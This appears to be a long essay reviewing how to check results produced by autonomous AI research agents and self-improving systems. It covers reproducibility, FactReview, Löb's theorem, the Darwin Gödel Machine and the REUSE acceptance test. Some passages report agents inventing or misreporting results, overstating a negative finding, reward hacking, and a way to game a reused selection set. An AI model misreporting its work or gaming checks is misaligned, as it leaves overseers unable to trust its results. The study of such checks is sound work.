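A number is traceable if the agent stores it with the command that produced it, the exact versions of the code and data, the random seed, and the line of the log where it first appeared. A script can then check every number in the report against the log to find invented numbers and numbers copied from the wrong run. The script cannot detect a false log, so the logs should come from software that the agent cannot edit, and the recipient should repeat at least the runs behind the main claim.

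A repeated run may not give the same loss, even with the same seed, because a GPU's rounding errors can differ from run to run. Since the number of steps in five minutes depends on the processor, the recipient should train for the number of steps in the log rather than for five minutes. With seed noise of 0.002, a repeat that gives 0.991 supports the logged 0.990, while one that gives 1.000 suggests the log is wrong or the agent left something out of its description.

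The files needed for this check are often not public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed 24 AI research systems and found that 83% had public code but only 38% had public seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, a recipient can try the method but cannot repeat the run that produced a particular number. Only 38% of the systems reported any way of checking that their results were new. That figure is less certain, because two people classifying the same systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

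A repeat can succeed even if the program does not match its description. Kong and colleagues note that AI-written code can run and still implement the wrong algorithm. Suppose the agent's optimizer just shrinks every step by the same factor. A repeat would give 0.990 again, although the optimizer does not treat noisy directions differently. To test the description, the recipient can give the optimizer two parameters, one whose slope is always 1 and one whose slope alternates between 3 and −1. Both slopes average 1, so ordinary gradient descent moves the two parameters equally far over an even number of steps. An optimizer that damps noisy directions should move the parameter with the constant slope farther.

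### What FactReview checks by running code

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, automated such checks for whole papers. Their system lists a paper's claims and compares each one with the literature, the derivations, the code and the design of the experiments. When only a run can settle a claim, an agent runs the paper's code. The result counts as evidence only if

$$(d_o, m_o, \theta_o) = (d_c, m_c, \theta_c)$$

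where d is the dataset and the part of it used, m is the measure, θ is the model, and the subscripts stand for the run's output and the claim. A loss on training text, for example, is not evidence for a claim about validation text.

If the code crashes, the agent may correct software versions, file paths and launch settings in up to three rounds. It may not change the model, the data or the evaluation, and it may not make repairs just because its result differs from the published number. Without these restrictions, an agent could keep editing until the numbers matched and confirm almost any paper.

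Published code does not guarantee that a reader can test a paper's results. Of 28 papers with code, 14 had at least one experiment that ran to completion, and only 8 yielded valid evidence for at least one claim. Missing files or other resources caused problems for 11 papers, and software environments caused problems for 9.

One of the papers described a program that generates city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran it twice on the same scene, once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district". Both runs produced images, but the program had passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the textures. A simpler AI reviewer that only read the paper and the code's documentation had accepted the claim that the instructions control the result.

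Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers in which people had labelled claims as sound, flawed, doubtful or impossible to verify. It accepted 6.8% of the flawed or doubtful ("bad") claims, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex accepted 15.3% under the same instructions. FactReview also failed to confirm 22% of the sound claims. Running code helped less than checking the literature. On the 28 papers with code, the share of bad claims accepted rose only from 6.5% to 8.0% when FactReview did not run the code, whereas removing the literature check from the full test lowered the share of problems found by 14.6 percentage points. FactReview uses fixed rules to decide the final label. When a language model applied the same rules to the same evidence, it accepted 12.4% of the bad claims.

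Graduate students who reviewed papers with FactReview's help found 9.4 known problems per paper in 25 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes on their own. The system had prepared its reports beforehand, so the 25 minutes exclude its running time. The comparison may also favor FactReview somewhat, because its own software produced the initial list of claims, which people then corrected and extended.

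A checker that starts from a finished paper also has to work out what the paper reports. In *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the hypotheses, experiments and results of 20 papers, then asked the papers' authors to correct them. The authors were mostly satisfied with the descriptions, but about 70% of the nearly 1,600 results were missing or wrong. Newer models may do better. An automated research system can avoid the problem by providing its results in a data file along with the text.

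Snelleman and colleagues also keep each paper's interpretation fixed. They count an automated reproduction as successful if it gives similar results that pass the original authors' test, so a badly reasoned paper can still be fully reproducible.

### Reports that leave out failed attempts

A report that gives only the explanation that passed a test is as misleading as a log that lists only the changes the agent kept. If the agent tested twenty false explanations at the 5% level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

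*The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that many claims about AI systems making discoveries are not open to disproof, as scientific claims must be. Readers cannot test a claim about how well a system does research if they see only its successes. For example, an AI-written paper passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading AI conference. The system's developers had submitted three papers, which suggests a success rate of one in three. But they had chosen those three by hand from 256 candidates, according to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). One success in 256 is 0.4%. The true rate could be higher, since nobody reviewed the other 253, but one in three is clearly wrong for the system working alone.

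Mossel also notes that companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an agent's search. Readers need the full transcript to tell whether a person supplied the main idea, and access to the training data to tell whether it already contained that idea. He proposes that developers publish the model, the training algorithm, the training data with a search tool, and every transcript.

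Few commercial developers are likely to accept these terms, and the recipient of report (e) doesn't need all of them. New training runs can show whether the optimizer works, whoever invented it. The terms matter more for a claim that the agent made the discovery alone, or that it made a team more productive. A claim about productivity also requires an estimate of what the same team would have achieved without the agent. For report (e), the essential record is a complete list of runs and analyses, including those that crashed or found nothing. The software that launches the runs can write this list automatically.

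### Whether the explanation follows

The retested gain of 0.006 is compatible with the agent's explanation, but also with others. For example, the new optimizer may just take smaller steps, in which case the old one should do equally well with a lower learning rate. If the agent's explanation is right, the gain should shrink when there is less noise to damp. The recipient can test this by retuning both optimizers and repeating the comparison with 16 times as much text in each batch, which reduces the noise in the slopes to about a quarter. If the gain stays at 0.006, the explanation is probably wrong.

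A computer can carry out each of these experiments, but no fixed procedure can list every rival explanation or decide when the list is long enough. Software can detect some contradictions. The city-scene paper credited one component with the largest improvement in image quality, but FactReview found that, by the paper's own figures, removing that component made the error score worse by 4.49, while removing another made it worse by 15.38. In report (e), however, the explanation contradicts none of the numbers, and the agent never ran the experiments that could have contradicted it.

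### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separated the engineering of research from its reasoning. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and web access to write a paper good enough for the conference. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the answer more closely than most referees could.

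The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The researchers helped only by fixing a bug in the agents' software, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a clearer rewrite. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers.

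Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that detects when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, without knowing the correct answers. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He considered the alarm that the agent proposed instead a copy of earlier methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but 0.60 on real ones, and guessing would score 0.5. The main text and the appendix also described different procedures for the alarm, which an automated check might have caught.

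The other paper examined whether changes to a language model's parameters can measure and control its personality traits. The reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent had picked five traits, such as cheerful and formal, without a principled reason, and that its results did not extend to ten. The agent mainly measured a trait by the share of the model's words that came from a list typical of that trait. This is close to circular, because the agent had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the model would use such words more often whatever else it had learned. Africa also saw no practical use for the method, which did no better than an existing one under equal conditions. Tracing every number to its log would not have revealed these faults.

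Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, and both papers exceeded the page limit. But the reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own. The agents had dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or handmade data. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

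Criticism from AI reviewers did not help much. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. However, it listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI reviewers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the agents' review tool recognised bad research, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejected everything would have done equally well.

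Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases probably don't explain the rejections, since the main faults are specific and the AI reviewers had also identified many of them. The rejections are also unlikely to be due to a weakness of one model. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, it found a better dataset but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

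The agents in the experiment had to deliver a paper and could not report failure, which may be why one of them presented a few failed tests as a general negative result. Anyone who commissions such research should let the agent return the logs and report that it found no answer.

### Judging an idea without running the experiment

If experts or language models could tell which ideas will work, many experiments would be unnecessary. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well expert ratings of ideas match ratings of the finished projects. They randomly assigned ideas for new ways of prompting language models to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying them out. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. Experts had rated the ideas beforehand, and 58 experts reviewed the finished projects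 without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also had lower final scores, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

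Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see how well it worked, and noticed missing baselines and high computing costs. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned evaluation by people with a cheaper automatic one, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusion. For most measures, an idea's first score was only weakly related to its later one.

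Wen and colleagues asked a narrower question with an objective answer, which is which of two ideas will do better on more of the benchmarks in a given set. They collected pairs of methods from published papers, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that people had checked. Each test pair contained at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the model could search only older papers. It chose correctly 77% of the time.

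Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored about 50%, which Wen and colleagues regard as no better than guessing. That may be slightly harsh, because they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

They also compared the trained system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%), and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). That is a small sample for concluding that the system is better than experts. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, the system was right on 21 (63.6%). Coin flips would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

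The 77% also depends on what the papers report. Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the alternatives, so a model could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had performed better. But they used published results as the correct answers. If researchers tuned their own method more carefully than the baseline, the system learns to predict the outcome of that unfair comparison.

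Even 77% accuracy is too low for accepting results without running experiments. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, 10 of which work, and a predictor classifies both good and bad ideas correctly 77% of the time. It will approve about 8 of the good ideas and 21 of the 90 bad ones. The agent then runs 29 experiments instead of 100, which may be worth losing two good ideas. But if it skipped the experiments and adopted every approved idea, nearly three quarters of them would not work.

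Whether such predictors save work in practice is still uncertain. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models predict outcomes at least as well as leading models, but its experiments do not show how much these predictions would help in choosing which ideas to try.

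## Letting a system accept its own improvements

Karpathy's autoresearch loop keeps every edit that lowers the validation loss, and nobody reviews the decision. The stakes are higher when the edits change the agent itself, because each accepted change affects how the agent proposes and tests the next one. If the agent in the invented example may rewrite its own code and runs for months with no recipient to check its results, it needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The strictest rule requires a proof that the change is an improvement. Working systems accept a better benchmark score instead, which allows *false promotions*, where a system keeps a change as an improvement although it isn't one.

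### Accepting only proved improvements

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. Its utility u is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, and computing time counts as a cost. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and attempted proofs until it proves a theorem of the form

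$$u(\text{run the rewrite now}) \;>\; u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching})$$

The program then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side is the value of waiting, which includes the value of any better rewrite the program might find later. A rewrite that helps a little but rules out something better therefore fails the test, which is why Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal. His theorem assumes that the axioms do not contradict each other. If they did, the program could prove anything, including that it should delete its own problem solver.

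The axioms have to describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and how the environment responds to the program's actions. An engineer can state exactly what a processor does, but not how a neural network will respond to a new optimizer. The program may record what it observes as a theorem, so it could use the two losses in log (c), 1.000 and 0.990, in a proof. To derive the expected loss of future runs from these numbers, it needs axioms about how much runs vary and how often new optimizers work. If those axioms were wrong, a valid proof could still lead the program to adopt a useless optimizer.

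Even with true axioms, many good rewrites have no proof, or none that the program could find in time. Schmidhuber acknowledges both limits but argues that they should not worry us, because humans cannot do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. Adam is a counterexample, since people adopted the optimizer for good practical reasons although its convergence proof was wrong. Changes to AI agents are even harder to reason about. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the effect of a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, depends on the model's training and the task, and that a tool designed for one setup can confuse the agent in another.

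### Löb's theorem

Another obstacle arises when the new version of the program will also use proofs to justify rewriting itself. The old version cannot check each of those later rewrites in advance, so it needs a general argument that the new version acts only on what it proves and that whatever it proves is true. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents the old version from proving the second claim.

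Let T be the program's axioms and rules of inference, and let □P stand for "T proves P". The statement "if T proves P, then P is true" is then □P → P. Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

A consistent T can therefore vouch for its own proofs of P only if it can already prove P.

Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves gives a sentence S that is equivalent to □S → P. Suppose T proves □P → P. Now reason inside T and assume □S, which means that T proves S. Then T also proves □S → P, and it proves □S because it can check its own proof of S. So T proves P, which gives □P, and P follows by the supposition. This argument inside T shows that □S implies P. Since S is equivalent to that implication, T proves S. T therefore proves □S too, and from S and □S it proves P.

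Let P be the statement "rewrite 57 is an improvement". Suppose the old version must decide whether to approve a successor that may one day prove P and act on it. The old version cannot show in advance that a proof of P would guarantee that P is true, unless it can already prove P itself. The same holds for every later rewrite, so the old version would have to prove beforehand that each one is an improvement. It could instead give the successor a weaker set of axioms that it can prove sound. But each successor would have to weaken the axioms again for the next, and after many rewrites they would be too weak to prove anything useful.

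Schmidhuber correctly notes that a proof of the required theorem automatically covers all later self-changes, because the utility includes everything that follows, but this does not show that such a proof exists. He suggests that the program could easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher is beneficial. However, a faster search is valuable only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the program cannot simply assume that its own proofs lead to good rewrites. A faster problem solver that returns the same answers avoids this difficulty, because the program can compare the old and new solvers directly.

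The obstacle also disappears if the system cannot change the part that accepts or rejects its rewrites. People can examine that part once, as they do with Lean's proof kernel, so the system never has to prove its own reliability.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it instructions and tools. It changes only the program, not the language model. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

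The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a sample of benchmark tasks, starting with ten. Agents that seem strong get more.
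4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The agents' changes included better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs. Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions, both of which did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements never helped to produce further improvements. In the other, there was no archive, and each agent built on the most recent one.

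A 30-point rise is too large to be mostly luck, but it probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the same benchmark guided the search. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered it to keep only solvable tasks, but a later OpenAI audit found at least 82 tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. The archive limits the damage from a bad change because the system can return to an older agent, which a loop that keeps only its latest version cannot do.

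Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that instead guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its archive or the way it chose parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. This gives the search more freedom but makes it more important to keep the final test out of the system's reach.

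### How errors build up

Suppose every change that an agent proposes lowers its accuracy by 1 point, and the agent tests each change on 250 fresh items, which gives a standard error of 2 points. Each change will then have a 31% chance of looking like an improvement. After 100 rounds, the agent will have accepted about 31 changes and lost about 31 points of accuracy. But each accepted change scored better than the version it replaced, by 1.3 points on average, so the logged gains will total about 40 points.

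Requiring each change to be significant at the 5% level would reduce the 31 false promotions to about two. But if the changes had no effect rather than a harmful one, about ten in 200 rounds would still pass this test.

Real systems usually test every change on the same items, which alters how the errors build up. Suppose the current version is right 60% of the time but scores 66% because it happens to suit these items. A new version with a true accuracy of 63% will probably score about 63%, and the agent will reject it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect lock-in. The inflated score leads the agent to reject some harmful changes it would otherwise accept, but also some good ones.

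Hu and Tang model a single round as follows. Candidate k has a true effect Δₖ on accuracy, and the agent measures

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

Here ηₖ is the candidate's own error, and c is an error that all candidates in the round share because the agent compares them with the same current version on the same items. The true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If there is no shared error and each measurement has a standard error e, the best rule for a single round is to accept the top candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

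$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

If the average proposal lowers the score by 7 points, s is also 7, and the two versions disagree on a tenth of the test items, the threshold is about 9 points with 16 items and 0.6 points with 256. Keeping whichever version scores better is therefore close to the best rule when there are enough items, but much too lenient when there are few, at least if each round uses fresh items.

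### What happened in complete runs

Hu and Tang tested these ideas on small Qwen language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model gets its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, reused in every round, and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured the true effects of the changes on 600 held-out items. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

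They wrote down their hypotheses and design before the main study, which covered four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds each and 20 rounds per run. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the held-out ones. With 256, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. The table shows how much this difference grew during the runs, in percentage points, excluding any difference the starting instruction already had.

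| Selection items | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The excess grows more slowly in later rounds, as expected if lock-in occurs. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, so they treat lock-in as a possible explanation.

A system can improve even when its score is inflated. On TREC, the smaller model really gained 13.7 points with 16 items and 24.2 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, however, its score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. Much of the real improvement came early, when the model replaced a one-sentence instruction with a more detailed one. Hu and Tang measured the true effect of every proposal in separate runs, and found that only 4% to 39% of proposals after the first round were improvements, depending on the model and task. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B,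 started from an instruction that was already good, its scores with 16 items rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

Stricter acceptance did not help, even though most later proposals were harmful. Hu and Tang tried two stricter rules. The first was a version of the threshold above, using estimates from earlier runs. The second chose the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 items, these rules finished on average 2.1 and 1.6 points below simple acceptance, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the threshold rule excludes an advantage of more than about 0.1 points.

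On TREC, a standard significance test finished 7.4 and 12.3 points below simple acceptance for the two models. With only 16 items, the test rarely accepts a change, because even a new instruction that breaks nothing must fix at least five items to pass. Across eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted two changes, compared with 22 under simple acceptance, so it missed most of the large early improvements. Lock-in may also have left fewer harmful changes for the stricter rules to stop.

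Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop has never used makes the reported gain more accurate. With a 16-item selection set, this required about a tenth more evaluations and removed the average bias. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the typical gain. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. They studied only changes to instructions, so a system that rewrites its tools or training code could behave differently.

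### An error budget for the whole run

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a procedure designed to make it likely that an entire run has no false promotions, even if every change is tested on the same items. REUSE starts with a selection set of n items that each system either passes or fails. In every round, the agent proposes K candidates and may use any other data to develop them. REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on the selection set. The agent then sees only which candidate REUSE accepted, if any, and no scores or results on individual items.

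The comparison is a sign test. It ignores items that both systems pass or both fail. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it wins each remaining item with a probability of at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance that a fair coin, flipped once for each remaining item, lands heads at least as many times as the candidate won. Nine wins and one loss, for example, give a p-value of 11/1,024, or about 0.011.

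In round 10, the candidates depend on REUSE's earlier decisions, which depended on the same selection-set items, so an ordinary sign test is no longer valid. REUSE solves this by counting all the possible histories. Suppose it accepted two changes in the first nine rounds. There are 36 ways to choose those two rounds and, with four candidates per round, 16 ways to choose the winners, which makes 576 histories. Each history leads to four new candidates, so 2,304 comparisons are possible in round 10. For each history, the agent's data and random choices determine the candidates without using the selection set. The sign test is therefore valid for each comparison separately, and REUSE makes it strict enough to cover all of them at once.

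In general, for round t after p promotions, each comparison may use a share of the total error level α equal to

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

The last two factors in the denominator count the possible comparisons. The other factors divide α among rounds and numbers of promotions. Since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … never exceeds 1, the shares never add up to more than α, however long the run lasts. REUSE uses half of each share for the sign test and half for a lower bound on the size of the gain.

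With α = 0.05, t = 10, p = 2 and K = 4, the formula gives

$$\delta = \frac{0.05}{110 \times 12 \times 36 \times 64} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$$

If two systems disagree on a fraction d of all items, the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is roughly

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

For d = 10%, this is 4.3 percentage points with 2,000 items and 1.9 with 10,000. With 2,000 items, the two systems would disagree on about 200. The candidate would have to win at least 140 of those, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level would require 113. The formula is an approximation for large samples. A candidate whose true gain was exactly at this limit would pass only about two times in three.

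The limit rises as the run continues. In round 50, after ten promotions, it is 7.4 points with 2,000 items and 3.3 points with 10,000. But later improvements are usually smaller, so a long-running system will eventually need a larger or fresh selection set.

Sun and colleagues show that some increase is unavoidable for a broad class of similar rules, because even yes-or-no answers reveal something about the selection set. An agent could attach a useless feature to each of many real improvements and note which combinations pass. The useless features in those combinations tend to be ones that happen to suit the items in the selection set. The agent could then combine these features into a candidate that has no real advantage but still passes a fixed threshold.

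The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95% when α is 0.05, every accepted change in the run is a real improvement on the kind of task that the selection set represents. It depends on two assumptions:

- The selection set is a random sample of those tasks and has had no influence on the original system, the development data or the agent's random choices. A public benchmark may fail this condition if the language model saw it during training.
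- The agent learns about the selection set only through REUSE's decisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine would violate this assumption, since its agents read their own benchmark logs.

### What the guarantee costs

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on tabular data, where the task was to predict the type of forest from features such as elevation and soil. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the prediction program in each of 200 rounds. They repeated this with 30 seeds for each size of selection set and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. The table compares REUSE with some of the other rules. The false promotions are for 2,000 items, and the last two columns give the final gain in true accuracy, in percentage points.

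| Rule | False promotions, out of all promotions | Gain, 2,000 items | Gain, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it scores higher | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Build on one of the four best versions so far | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Divide the 5% equally among all 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
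| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions with 10,000 items either, and its final accuracy was about as good as that of the best alternatives. But the rule that divides the error level equally also made no false promotions in either case, even though it has no guarantee against adaptive reuse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting histories was necessary on this task.

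REUSE's high final gain is also due in large part to the agent first screening its ideas on 20,000 development examples and submitting only the promising ones. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, the agent used the selection set only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues had REUSE test a candidate in every round, it accepted only one change per run on average with 2,000 items. Someone without a large development set should expect slower progress than the table suggests.

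REUSE also gives a lower bound on the total improvement. In the same ten runs, it certified an average gain of 0.74 points, far below the real gain of 6.38.

False promotions did little harm to final accuracy in this experiment. With 2,000 items, simply keeping the best candidate led to 75 false promotions, but the final gain was almost the same as with REUSE. The worst lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and later improvements made up for such losses. This agrees with Hu and Tang's finding that stricter rules did not improve the final result. REUSE would have helped little with their smallest selection sets, because with 16 items and four candidates, even a first candidate that broke nothing would have to fix at least ten items to pass.

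If only the final system matters, simple acceptance followed by a test on unused data may be enough. REUSE is more useful when each accepted change has to be right. An accepted change can make the code more complicated or slower, and other researchers may copy it into their own systems. A list of changes that contains one false promotion in five is a poor guide to what works.

### What the guarantee does not cover

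REUSE can only establish that a change improves performance on the chosen tasks and scoring rule. If the tests reject correct programs, as some in SWE-bench do, a change that helps an agent guess what those tests require counts as an improvement. Reward hacking also counts if it would work equally well on new items. If the score ignores speed and safety, a change that improves it may still make the system slower or less safe. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the method to control such properties too.

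The guarantee also applies only to the exact system that REUSE tested. If that system is a trained network, its advantage may come from a lucky random seed rather than the new optimizer. Testing the optimizer itself would require a new training run for each item in the selection set, and 2,000 pairs of five-minute runs take two weeks on one processor.

The guarantee also does not carry over to a new task or a larger model. Changes that REUSE accepted in a model with 50 million parameters would need retesting in one with 50 billion, like any other design choice.

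## How the limits of checking affect the pace and direction of AI research

A computer can test the GPU kernel in the invented delivery within minutes, but directly testing the advice about a larger model takes about a million times as much compute as the agent's own run. If AI research as a whole is like this, automation will speed up the easily checked parts first and by much more, and the remaining parts will determine how fast the whole field moves. This argument rests on two premises: AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can score the result, and many decisions in AI research are design choices that only expensive experiments can test.

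### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei claims that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easy its solutions are to check. He calls this the "verifier's law". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes only seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

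The reason is that AI systems learn such tasks by trial and error. A model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If a check takes one second on one processor, a thousand processors can score 86 million attempts a day. If each check requires a five-minute training run on one processor, they can score 288,000 a day. If a check occupies all thousand processors for five weeks, as a single training run of a very large model may, they can score about ten attempts a year.

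Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular. The solved benchmarks therefore include few tasks that could prove the law wrong. He also does not measure the proportionality that the law claims.

Anthropic measures progress on one checkable task by repeating the same test with every new model. The model must speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved,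 and that real training runs would not speed up this much.

Choosing what to try next in a research project is much harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and that of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. But nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

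These two tests use different scales, so they do not show how much faster the checkable skill improved. The improvement in coding is easier to confirm, though, because anyone can time the faster code, whereas the evidence for better research judgement is one model's opinion of another's untested ideas.

Wei's leading example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. Wei notes that overfitting to such a problem does no harm, because the goal is to solve only that problem. But a design choice has to work in models that nobody has trained yet, so a search fails if its result works only on the test used to score it.

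A task's verifiability also depends on what people decide to check. Alperen Keles points out that two people would not write exactly the same tests for the same system. An agent that passes either set has met one person's idea of what matters.

### How the slower parts hold back the rest

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how one part of AI development can limit the rest. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose training has two necessary parts, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and AI can improve only the second. If their costs add up, then

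$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

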